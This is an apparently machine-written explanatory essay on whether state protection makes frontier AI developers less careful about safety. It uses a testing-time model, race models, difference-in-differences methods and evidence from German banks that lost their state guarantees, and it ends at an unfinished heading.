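# Detecting moral hazard in frontier AI developers' observable safety conduct

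## What moral hazard means for an AI developer and what outsiders can observe

Moral hazard occurs when a person or firm takes less care because it expects someone else to bear part of a loss. The idea comes from insurance, and economists have long applied it to banks. People now raise the same concern about the companies that build the most advanced AI. If such a company expects the government to rescue, favour or spare it after a failure, it has less reason to spend time and money on preventing one. Outsiders have to judge the company's motives from a limited public record. A company that cuts its safety testing short may be counting on the government, or it may be afraid that a rival will release first.

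Car insurance is a small-scale example of moral hazard. An insured driver pays less for a crash and so has a little less reason to slow down. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, looked for this effect in data from the fifty US states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998, when most states made insurance compulsory. Road deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point that the share of uninsured motorists fell, according to *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), a summary by NBER, which issued the paper. "No-fault" laws, which limit a driver's liability after an accident, also raised deaths. The increase was about 6% according to the paper's abstract and about 10% according to the summary, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

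The bank example is closer to the AI case because the protection came from the state. Sharma (2022), in *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard*, studied American savings and loans, which took deposits and financed home mortgages. In the 1980s a federal insurer kept some failed ones open with public money. In February 1989 President Bush announced that the insurer would close, and the agency that replaced it could at first only sell or liquidate failed lenders. Shareholders owned some savings and loans. They took the gains from risky loans and now stood to lose their stake if the lender failed. Depositors owned the others, called mutuals, and deposit insurance would repay them up to a limit under either policy. After the change, the shareholder-owned lenders moved towards safe securities, relative to the mutuals. Sharma estimates that if rescues had remained possible, the shareholder-owned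 lenders would have lent another $2.14 billion and held $4.5 billion less in securities.

Protection can make a firm more careful as well as more careless. A firm that expects to survive has future profits to guard, which economists call its franchise value, while a firm close to collapse with no hope of rescue has little to lose and may gamble. Sharma expected protection to make savings and loans more careless overall, because the federal insurer often rescued them whether a general slump or bad management had caused their failure. Which effect is stronger for an AI developer depends on how much it has to lose and how the state chooses whom to save, a trade-off that can be stated exactly in a formal model.

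### Forms of state protection

State protection means any government action that would reduce a developer's loss after failure or harm. It could take several forms:

- Rescue money: the government pays to keep a developer from going under, which is the sense of "too big to fail" in a report on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, by Axios (2025).
- Loan guarantees: the government promises to repay lenders if the developer cannot, as OpenAI's finance chief seemed to suggest for data-centre chips in a remark that appears in Senator Elizabeth Warren's office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).
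- Liability relief: a law shields the developer from paying for harm, as one proposal would for developers that did not cause "critical harms" intentionally or recklessly and that met its other terms, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026).
- Forbearance: a government chooses not to enforce or impose rules it could apply, as US regulators did in the 1980s when they let savings and loans operate with less capital.
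- Favour as a military supplier: a defence ministry keeps buying from a developer in trouble, or steers new contracts to it, because it does not want to lose the supplier.

OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and said the bill's approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people use the technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on stricter bills, told Fortune (2026) that developers would get "near total protection from liability" in exchange for a very weak requirement. Support for a bill shows that a company would like the protection, but not that it expected to get it, let alone that it took less care in the meantime.

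Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that a developer could expect government help that nobody has promised, because no government can credibly commit to letting a critical industry collapse or to leaving disaster victims without relief. Economists sometimes call the resulting carelessness "charity hazard". Trout writes that it would arise in AI only if a disaster were big enough to force an emergency response and the industry looked so important to the economy or to national security that the government would prop it up afterwards. Trout thinks that the dangers experts warn of, such as AI-assisted weapons attacks and failures of critical infrastructure, meet the first condition, and that the second is increasingly likely to be met. But a bad accident might also bring a crackdown, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, and a developer that expects one has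 good reason to be careful. Trout also took a cursory look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that the government's charity there was quite limited.

Government support in good times is different from a rescue after a failure. *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, from the advocacy group AI Now Institute, counts federal tax credits, the push for government agencies to adopt AI and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant as a bailout that has already begun. Companies receive most of this help whether or not anything goes wrong. If anything, it leaves them with more to lose, so on its own it gives them no reason to take less care. It bears on moral hazard only if it leads a developer to expect a rescue after a failure.

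A company can also escape part of a loss without help from the state. If damages exceed everything it owns, bankruptcy limits what it pays, and the victims bear the rest. Trout finds little evidence of this problem among the major AI developers, but it could still explain carelessness at a smaller one.

### What developers publish

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies usually publish a safety framework that describes the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

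In a typical framework, the company names a threshold, such as the point at which a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It then lists the security measures and safeguards it will apply to a model that reaches that point. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a release, and eight include them for halting development. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

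Much of the wording in the frameworks is loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Companies lost marks for phrases such as "may consider", which make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

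When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (also called a model card) that reports the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Stelling and colleagues left these cards out of their scoring, partly because the cards vary in depth even between models from the same company. Because of this variation, a card with little detail is weak evidence that the developer did little testing.

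Outside evaluators provide evidence that the developer does not write itself. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In 2026 METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities that readers of a system card could not have discovered. But such reports exist only where a company has given the evaluator access.

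### What outsiders can see

The public record of a developer's safety conduct comes down to a handful of things.

| What an outsider can see | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The text of a framework and its revisions | Whether staff follow it |
| Dates of releases, and sometimes of tests | How much work went into each day of testing |
| System cards, including late or missing ones | Results that the developer left out |
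| Evaluators' reports | Whatever lay outside the access they had |
| Staff departures and the reasons people give | Whether those reasons are complete or fair |

Outsiders usually can't see a developer's own risk estimates, the tests it never ran or the releases it cancelled. These gaps bias the record in both directions. A cancelled release may be the most careful decision a developer makes all year, but it gets no credit from outsiders if it keeps the decision private. Not running a test shows less care, yet outsiders usually have no way to notice the omission. The record is further distorted because a developer that publishes its failures gives critics more to work with than one that hides them.

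### Promises, practice and risk

A developer can weaken a promise, weaken its practice or run a greater risk, and any one of these can happen without the other two. For example, a company that deletes a pledge to test its models every three months, but keeps testing them that often, has weakened only its promise. It may even have done so for a reason opposite to moral hazard. According to Stelling and colleagues, SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, so stricter regulation gives companies a motive to promise less.

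A developer's safety practice can also get worse while its written commitments stay the same. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. This shows only a lapse in disclosure, since xAI may have run tests that it did not publish. Risk can also grow when a new model is more capable than the last, even if the developer's commitments and tests don't change. And a developer that drops a useless test does less safety work without increasing the risk.

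Moral hazard concerns how much care a developer takes in practice, but a revised safety framework is direct evidence only of what the developer promises. Inferring carelessness from a revision requires some sign that the work itself changed. Stelling and colleagues warn that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a careful company with sparse documents from a careless one with detailed commitments.

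### What a claim of moral hazard has to show

Someone who says that state protection made a developer less careful has to establish four things:

1. The developer expected protection.
2. That expectation rose or fell at a known time.
3. The developer's safety conduct then changed.
4. The conduct would not have changed otherwise.

The savings and loans come close to meeting all of these. They had watched the government rescue failed lenders, a public announcement marked when the rescues ended, and their balance sheets showed what they did next. For AI developers, even the first is hard to establish, because companies do not publish their expectations and outsiders have to infer them from lobbying, contracts and stray remarks.

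The second problem may be worse. If Trout is right that governments can never credibly refuse to save a critical industry, developers may have expected a rescue for years. Their care could then have been too low throughout, and outsiders would have no earlier period without that expectation to compare it with. A finding that developers' conduct had not changed would therefore not rule out moral hazard.

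The fourth item calls for a control group of similar firms that the change did not affect. Their conduct suggests what the affected firms would have done without it. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group's conduct shifted over the same period. Suppose a government guarantees the debts of some AI developers and not others. The invented figures below are average days of safety testing before a release.

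| | Before the guarantee | After the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the guarantee | 60 | 40 |
| Developers without it | 50 | 42 |

The developers with the guarantee cut their testing by 20 days. Those without it cut theirs by 8 days, perhaps because competition was speeding everybody up. Subtracting the second change from the first gives (40 − 60) − (42 − 50) = −12, so the guarantee accounts for an estimated 12 of the 20 days. The two groups can start from different levels, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the guarantee. Nobody can observe that directly, though it is more plausible if the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

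Sharma used this kind of comparison, with the mutuals as the control group. Subtracting the control group's results removed the effects of other new laws that affected both kinds of lender equally. Researchers have used the same method to study German banks that lost a state guarantee. The method is much harder to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers that one company's unusual decision can greatly change an average. If a protection covers the whole industry, there are also no unprotected developers to use as a control group.

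Rivals also react to one another. If, in the invented example, the developers without the guarantee made 5 days of their 8-day cut to keep up with those that had it, they would have cut only 3 days without that pressure. The true effect of the guarantee on the developers that had it would then be 17 days, not 12.

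## Why expected protection and competition produce the same conduct

A developer that spends longer testing a model lowers the chance of a disaster but gives its rivals time to catch up. It has a reason to stop testing sooner if competition increases its losses from each week of delay, or if it expects state protection to reduce its losses from a disaster. In a simple mathematical model, competition and protection can have exactly the same effect on testing, though in some versions protection leads to more testing.

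### A model of testing time

Suppose a developer tests a model for s weeks before releasing it. Each week costs r dollars in lost lead over its rivals. With no testing the chance of a disaster is p₀, and testing lowers it to p₀·e^(−ks), where k measures how quickly the tests reduce the danger. A disaster costs L dollars, and the state absorbs a share g of that. The developer's expected cost is:

cost = r·s + p₀·e^(−ks)·(1 − g)·L

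The first term grows with every week of testing and the second shrinks. The total is lowest when one more week costs exactly as much as it saves:

r = k·p₀·e^(−ks)·(1 − g)·L

Dividing both sides by k·p₀·(1 − g)·L and taking logarithms gives −ks = ln(r / (k·p₀·(1 − g)·L)). The best testing time is therefore:

s* = (1/k)·ln(k·p₀·(1 − g)·L / r)

If r is larger than k·p₀·(1 − g)·L, even the first week of testing costs the developer more than it saves, so the developer does best to skip testing altogether.

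Software engineering has a rule of the same form. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) describes a version by Goel and Okumoto, who weighed the cost of more testing, including any delay to the release, against the extra cost of fixing faults afterwards. Under their rule, too, a developer does no testing when testing or delay costs too much. The main difference in the AI version is that someone other than the developer may pay for part of the damage.

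For illustration, suppose k is 0.1, so that each week of testing removes roughly a tenth of the remaining risk. Suppose also that p₀ is 2%, L is $50 billion and r is $25 million. Then k·p₀·L is $100 million, four times the weekly cost of delay, and the developer tests for 10 × ln 4, or about 13.9, weeks.

| | Share the state absorbs | Weekly cost of delay | Loss from a disaster | Weeks of testing | Remaining chance of disaster |
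|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | $25 million | $50 billion | 13.9 | 0.5% |
| State protection | Half | $25 million | $50 billion | 6.9 | 1% |
| Fiercer competition | None | $50 million | $50 billion | 6.9 | 1% |
| Protection that also doubles the loss | Half | $25 million | $100 billion | 13.9 | 0.5% |

Protection that covers half the developer's loss and competition that doubles the cost of delay both cut testing to 6.9 weeks. Testing time depends only on the ratio of the developer's own loss to the cost of delay, and each change halves that ratio. An outsider who knows only how long the developer tested therefore cannot tell which change occurred, and measuring the testing time more precisely wouldn't help.

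A developer may test for less time without taking less care. If better tools doubled k to 0.2, the developer at the starting point would test for only 10.4 weeks, but the remaining chance of disaster would fall to 0.25%.

### Why protection can lengthen testing

In the last row of the table, protection raises the developer's franchise value. Investors who expect the company to survive might value it more highly, giving it $100 billion to lose instead of $50 billion. The state absorbs half, which leaves the developer with the same $50 billion at stake, so it again tests for 13.9 weeks. If the state covered half of the original loss but none of the added value, the developer would have $75 billion at stake and would test for 17.9 weeks, longer than with no protection.

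Economists have found similar effects in models of banks. In *Bank Bailouts*, Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999) considered a central bank that commits in advance to rescue banks only in certain circumstances, such as an economy-wide shock. The promise makes banks more careful overall, because it makes survival more valuable to them and this effect outweighs the moral hazard. The condition, which the rescues of American savings and loans lacked, probably matters a great deal, since a bank cannot cause an economy-wide shock just by lending badly.

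*Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* (Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski, 2014) describes another way rescues can encourage care. A bank that expects other banks' failures to cause its own gains little from prudence, so protecting it from those failures can make it more prudent. For an AI developer, the equivalent danger is that a rival's accident leads the government to shut down the whole industry. A promise that careful developers could keep operating after such an accident would give every developer more reason to be careful.

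A developer also has to guess whether the state would help. Under Trout's two conditions, a developer can expect a rescue if the disaster is big enough to force a response and the industry is important enough to save. The developer does not have to be insolvent. The government might send emergency teams to contain the damage, pay relief to the victims, or offer the company favourable loans and contracts to speed its recovery. In each case the developer escapes a cost it would otherwise bear. Trout notes that the companies responsible for the *Deepwater Horizon* spill relied on the government's emergency services and funds, even if they eventually repaid the money.

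The same disaster could instead bring a regulatory backlash, as Three Mile Island did. Trout argues that the more likely a developer thinks a backlash is, the less it can count on a rescue. The two expectations only partly exclude each other, because a government could keep a company alive and still impose strict rules on it.

In the testing model, suppose the developer thinks a rescue and a backlash are equally likely. A rescue would reduce its loss from $50 billion to $25 billion, while a backlash would add the cost of new restrictions to the full $50 billion. If the restrictions cost $25 billion, the average loss is $50 billion and the developer tests for as long as it would if it expected neither. If they cost more, it tests for longer. An outsider would therefore need to know how the developer weighs the two possibilities to predict what it will do.

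The model also depends on the people in charge responding to the money at stake. Trout suspects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover a major accident. If this hunch is right, a promise of rescue would not change their conduct much either, and competition would be the more likely explanation for any cut in testing.

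### Races between developers

The testing model treats the loss from delay as fixed, but in practice it depends on what rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level S between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score finishes first. That team's AI works safely with probability S and otherwise causes a disaster.

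Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own choice, all of them choose the same S. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth S·e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when S·e/μ = 1/n, which gives:

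S = μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1

With four teams, an enmity of one half and μ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With eight teams the safety level falls to a quarter and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. A larger μ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

This race model does not include a government. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that giving every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster assumes that the disaster affects them all equally. Suppose the state would rescue the teams, so that a disaster is worth b to each of them instead of 0. A team that causes a disaster then loses only 1 − b, while the advantage of winning over losing stays at S·e. The equilibrium becomes S = μ(1 − b)/(e·n). If b is one third, the four teams lower their safety level from one half to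 one third. Adding two teams without a rescue would have the same effect.

The risk also depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. In the four-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 68% if each team learns its own capability, and to 61% if everyone's capability is public. A later paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), complicates this finding. In its model, firms watch for a rival that stops developing. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, a firm can stop first because it expects the other to follow. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster occurs. A change in what developers disclose could therefore alter their conduct even if protection and the number of rivals stayed the same.

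Theorists disagree about whether the size of the loss affects how firms behave in a race. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), firms may race however large the loss would be, because a shared catastrophe hurts them whichever company causes it. Developers in such a race would cut corners even if they expected no rescue, and promising them one would not change their conduct.

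In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the potential loss from a disaster does affect how fast firms develop. Two firms each choose their pace, and a disaster ends the profits of both. If the risk of disaster is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back to let safety work catch up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Protection that let the firms survive some disasters would lower the risk they face and might move an industry from restraint to racing. At intermediate risk, companies could also switch between the two because their expectations of each other changed, so a sudden drop in care does not prove that protection changed much.

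### Evidence that could separate the two causes

The length of testing does not distinguish protection from competition, but the two causes differ in whom they affect, when, and for which dangers.

| What outsiders might observe | If protection is the cause | If competition is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| One developer gains protection and the others do not | That developer cuts its testing | Its testing changes no more than the others' |
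| A rival releases a strong new model | Testing stays the same | Testing gets shorter soon afterwards |
| Tests for dangers of different sizes | Only tests for disasters big enough to bring a rescue get shorter | Tests for smaller failures get shorter too |
| Developers with no protection | They have no reason to cut testing | They cut testing as well |

A change in protection for a single company allows the clearest comparison, since the other companies can serve as a control group. But governments are likely to protect the developer that is growing fastest or that the military relies on most, and such a company might have changed its testing even without the protection.

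A cut in testing just after a rival's release suggests a response to competition. OpenAI's safety framework explicitly allows for adjustments if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) supports the idea that people react to rivals. In the experiment, pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and had a higher immediate payoff, but it increased that player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and the rules were otherwise the same.

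Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and there was weaker evidence that falling behind had the same effect. This suggests that a rival's behaviour could matter more than the private risk that state protection would reduce. However, the researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests were negative, and a short game between individuals is very different from a decision by a company's board.

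Even a clear reaction to a rival would not rule out moral hazard. In the testing model, doubling the cost of delay shortens testing by 6.9 weeks whether the state absorbs half the loss or none of it, provided the developer was testing for at least that long. Observers therefore cannot infer from a reaction of that size how much protection the developer expects. A rival's release could also lead to more testing, if the developer has already lost its lead and has less to gain by hurrying.

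The size of the danger looks like a better clue. Suppose the developer also tests for a smaller failure, which would cost $5 billion and has a 20% chance of happening without testing. With the other invented numbers unchanged, it also spends 13.9 weeks testing for this failure. If the state would absorb half the loss from a large disaster but nothing from the smaller failure, the developer halves only its testing for the large disaster. If the cost of delay doubles, it halves its testing for both.

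Competition can also lead developers to neglect only the worst dangers. Trout points out that customers notice when a chatbot invents a company's policies, so a developer can win business by making its product more reliable. It gets no such reward for preventing a rare catastrophe. The possibility of bankruptcy has a similar effect at smaller companies. Trout thinks a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt many AI start-ups.

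A better test would compare two dangers that customers ignore equally, only one of which is large enough to prompt a government to rescue the developer. If a well-funded developer cut its testing only for the larger danger, competition would be a poor explanation. But no government has announced how large a disaster would have to be to prompt a rescue, and developers rarely publish how much time they spend on each danger.

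### When protection intensifies competition

Protecting one developer can increase the competitive pressure on the others, so an unprotected developer may cut its testing because a competitor is protected. Those cuts look like evidence of competition, since the developer making them has nothing to gain from its competitor's rescue. *Banks without Parachutes* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2004) explains how this happens among banks. A bank with a government guarantee can attract deposits more cheaply, so it expands, which raises the interest that every bank has to pay depositors. The unprotected banks then earn less on each loan, have less to lose, and take bigger risks. *Competition Risk Shifting and Public Bail Out Policies* (Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel, 2011) found evidence of this effect in a large sample of banks from OECD countries.

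The guarantee's effect on the protected bank is less certain. If depositors cannot see how much risk the bank is taking when they set their terms, the guarantee may make it safer, because cheaper funding leaves it with more profit to protect. If they can see the risk, they normally charge a riskier bank more interest. The guarantee weakens that penalty, so the bank takes more risk. An AI developer's investors may be more like the depositors who cannot see the risk, because outsiders see so little of its safety work. If so, a guarantee could make the protected developer more careful and its rivals less careful, which is the opposite of ordinary moral hazard.

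The same chain of events could plausibly happen in AI. A developer whose debts the government guarantees can borrow more cheaply, buy more chips and release its next model sooner. Its rivals then lose more by waiting, so they cut their testing to keep up. That in turn makes the protected developer lose more by waiting. Using those rivals as a control group would therefore understate the effect of the guarantee.

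Even when expected protection and competition arise separately, it is difficult to divide the extra risk between them. Suppose that, in the testing model, the state absorbs half the loss and the cost of delay doubles. The developer stops testing entirely, and the chance of disaster rises from 0.5% to 2%. Whichever change came first raised the chance to 1%, and the second added the other percentage point. Protection therefore accounts for one third of the extra risk if it came first and two thirds if it came second.

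The same problem arises in a more detailed model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). In it, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, but would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. Gan attributes the difference both to competition for a commercial prize and to each developer ignoring the part of the added risk that falls on the others, much as a protected company ignores the part of a loss that falls on the state.

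When Gan removes competition first, the gap in the chance of catastrophe between racing and the common rule shrinks by more than 90%. Averaged over both orders of removal, competition accounts for 65% of the gap. For both figures, Gan assumes that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 25%, the figures fall to 69% and 44%.

Averaging is a reasonable compromise when the two causes are independent, but it gives the wrong answer when one produces the other. If a guarantee made the rivals speed up, and this doubled the protected developer's cost of delay, then all 1.5 points of extra risk in the testing example come from the guarantee, even though half of the lost testing time would look like a response to competition.

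## German banks that lost their state guarantee

In July 2001 the German government agreed to end the guarantees that protected the country's public banks. Economists have used the change to measure what firms do when they lose state protection. It is useful for this because its date is known, pressure from outside Germany forced it, and hundreds of other German banks that never had the guarantee can serve as a comparison. Local savings banks seem to have lent more cautiously afterwards, though one paper disputes this. The larger regional banks, called Landesbanken, took more risk.

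### How the guarantees ended

Local governments own the savings banks, which take deposits and lend to households and small firms in their own area. The federal states and the savings banks own the Landesbanken, which lend to bigger companies and raise much of their money by selling bonds. Under the guarantees, a bank's public owners had to give it enough capital to stay in business and had to repay its creditors if it could not. In practice, a savings bank could not become insolvent.

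The guarantees let public banks borrow cheaply. DW's *German Banks Lose State Backing* (2005) reports that Deutsche Bank, Commerzbank and other private competitors complained in 1999 to the European Commission, which polices state aid to companies in the EU. The Commission proposed changes in May 2001 and Germany accepted them in July, according to the Commission's *EU Agree Plan Ending State Aid to Public Banks* (2002). This was a negotiated settlement, not a court ruling as some economists call it, and the German side won a four-year transition. Debts a bank already had in July 2001 stayed guaranteed permanently. Debts it took on over the next four years stayed guaranteed if they fell due by the end of 2015. From 19 July 2005, new debts had no guarantee.

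*Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) reports that the agreement came much sooner than planned. The early timing helps researchers because banks that expect a change may adjust before it happens. The agreement was probably not a complete surprise, though. The savings banks' share of business lending rose by about 1.5 percentage points in 1999 and 2000, perhaps because they wanted to lend while the guarantee lasted.

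### Safer lending at the savings banks

The most detailed evidence comes from Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*. They had the yearly accounts of 87,702 firms that borrowed from 452 savings banks between 1996 and 2006. For each firm they calculated a safety score:

score = 0.717 × working capital/assets + 0.847 × retained earnings/assets + 3.107 × net profit/assets + 0.420 × net worth/liabilities + 0.998 × sales/assets

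A firm with a higher score is less likely to default. The researchers relied on the borrowers' financial accounts rather than the savings banks' own risk ratings, because a bank that has just lost its guarantee might revise its ratings.

After the guarantees ended, the average borrower's score was 7.5% higher and the average loan was 17.2% smaller, a drop of about €100,000. The savings banks had cut off their riskiest borrowers. The remaining borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more interest relative to government bonds, even though they were safer. Scores rose by 0.49 among new borrowers and by 0.13 among existing ones, so the banks mainly became more selective about new customers.

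The interest figure is the least certain of the three. A later version of *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) gives it as 88 basis points, while the other two figures hardly change.

All three figures compare savings banks before and after 2001, without a control group. Germany had a recession in 2002 and 2003, which should have made the average borrower riskier, so Gropp and colleagues see the higher scores as a sign that the banks were choosing borrowers more carefully. But Fischer and colleagues adjusted their borrower scores for a general improvement in credit quality over roughly the same years. If German firms were getting safer anyway, the guarantee's removal explains only part of the 7.5%.

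Gropp and colleagues therefore made two further comparisons. They first split the savings banks by how risky their borrowers had been before 2001, reasoning that the banks with riskier borrowers had gained more from the guarantee. Scores rose by 0.29 at those banks and by 0.08 at the others, as expected under moral hazard. However, the difference could also arise because banks with unusually poor scores in one period tend to drift back towards the average in the next. The two sets of banks had followed similar trends before 2001, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

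The second comparison used 877 other German banks as a control group. The researchers had no borrower accounts for these, so they measured the stability of each bank as a whole:

stability = (average profit + equity) / variability of profit

Profit and equity are measured as fractions of the bank's assets, and variability is the standard deviation of profit from year to year. The result is the number of standard deviations by which profit would have to fall to wipe out the bank's equity. The averages below are logarithms, and a higher number means a safer bank.

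| | 1995–2000 | 2001–2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings banks | 3.18 | 3.68 | +0.50 |
| Other German banks | 4.26 | 3.62 | −0.64 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is 0.50 − (−0.64) = 1.14. More than half of it comes from the other banks getting riskier. The researchers could not check whether the two groups had moved in parallel on this measure before 2001, because measuring profit variability takes several years of data and they had only one earlier figure per bank.

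A later rule change could also have encouraged caution. In December 2003 the savings banks' shared support fund announced that riskier members would have to pay more into it. But borrowers' scores had already risen in 2001 to 2003.

Gropp and colleagues think savings banks responded to losing the guarantee because their creditors had started to watch them more closely. Savings banks cut their uninsured debt from about 36% to 32% of assets and took more insured deposits, while other banks' funding mix did not change. Savings-bank bonds paid an average of 45 basis points more than government bonds in the twelve weeks before the agreement and 51 in the twelve weeks after. The gap for other banks' bonds fell from 108 to 106.

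The bond evidence is weaker than it looks, because these bonds were already trading before the agreement and so kept their guarantee. Fear of default should not have moved their prices much unless investors misunderstood the terms or doubted that the banks' owners would pay promptly.

### Riskier lending at the Landesbanken

Fischer and colleagues found the opposite at the Landesbanken. They studied 1,578 loans to German firms between 1997 and 2008. Nearly all were syndicated, meaning several banks lent the money together. A Landesbank led about a quarter of the loans. The researchers scored each borrower's safety relative to the average German firm.

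| | Before July 2001 | After July 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers from Landesbanken | −0.10 | −0.63 |
| Borrowers from other banks | −0.24 | −0.24 |

The Landesbanken did not charge for the extra risk. Other banks raised their interest rates by 54 basis points relative to those of the Landesbanken. The Landesbanken also did not pass the risk on, since they kept a slightly larger share of each loan than before.

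Lower franchise value could explain this. When the Landesbanken learned in 2001 that they would lose their cheap borrowing, they could expect less future profit, so they had less to lose by taking risks. Their creditors had no reason to demand more interest from a riskier bank, because new bonds would still carry the guarantee until 2005.

If this explanation is right, the banks with the most to lose from the change should have reacted most strongly. Fischer and colleagues ranked the Landesbanken by how far their credit ratings fell once the guarantee had gone. Relative to the other banks, borrowers' scores at the hardest-hit banks fell by 0.39 and interest rates fell by 50 basis points. The hardest-hit banks also sold the most bonds while the guarantee lasted. Sachsen LB, Saxony's state bank, sold 15.8 times as much public debt during the four-year transition as in the two years before it.

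These results are good evidence that banks become less careful when their franchise value falls. They are much weaker evidence that state guarantees make banks safer, because the Landesbanken took the extra risk with guaranteed money. In the testing model, this corresponds to a developer having less to lose from a disaster while the state still absorbs the same share of the loss. Both give a bank reason to be careless, and the second is ordinary moral hazard. Fischer and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow long transitions when they end a guarantee.

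The Landesbanken also kept some protection. The states still owned them, and Fischer and colleagues describe the change as replacing an explicit guarantee with a weaker, implicit one. HSH Nordbank, a Landesbank in northern Germany, later received state aid, which the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 September 2011 on State aid granted by Germany* (2011) addresses. Creditors who expected such help would have had little reason to watch these banks closely, even after 2005.

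The sample also includes few Landesbanken. Only eight were active in this loan market, so unusual decisions at two or three of them could account for much of the result. German banks that had no guarantee to lose also did badly in the financial crisis. The *Research Handbook on State Aid in the Banking Sector* (2017) attributes most of the country's bank losses to the Landesbanken and the five largest commercial banks together. The end of the guarantee may have added to the Landesbanken's losses, but it is unlikely to explain all of them.

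### Whether the studies can be reconciled

The savings banks and the Landesbanken may have reacted differently because the guarantee was worth more to the Landesbanken. Savings banks got 60% of their funding from customer deposits, which deposit insurance still covered after 2001, so they lost little of their cheap funding and therefore little franchise value. The Landesbanken depended on the bond market, where the guarantee had mattered most.

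This answer raises another problem. A group of economists who advise the German government argued in 2004 that losing the state guarantee should not affect savings banks directly, because they relied on insured deposits. If so, it is odd that the savings banks cut their risk so much. Their managers may have reacted to the new law itself, which made it possible for a savings bank to go bankrupt for the first time.

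Two studies of the savings banks themselves are harder to reconcile. Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, found that savings banks took more risk after the guarantees ended. In their account, the Landesbanken's borrowing costs rose, and the increase spread to the savings banks through the public banking network. Higher costs reduced the savings banks' franchise value, and they responded by taking more risk. Körner and Schnabel found that closer attention from creditors did not cause the higher costs, which contradicts Gropp and colleagues' explanation.

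Both studies could be right. Gropp and colleagues studied the average effect on savings banks. Körner and Schnabel trace the change to the Landesbanken, and savings banks' costs rose more if their own Landesbank was downgraded further. Savings banks could have become safer on average while those with the weakest Landesbanken improved less or even became riskier.

One result in the first study seems to count against this. Gropp and colleagues found safer borrowers in regions where the Landesbank was downgraded more. But that comparison covers the whole period, including the years before any downgrade, so it may only show that those regions always had safer firms.

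More risk-taking by an AI developer after a government withdraws its support could mean that the support had been making the developer careful, but it could also mean that the developer was using its remaining protection while it lasted.

### Expected rescues and regional politics

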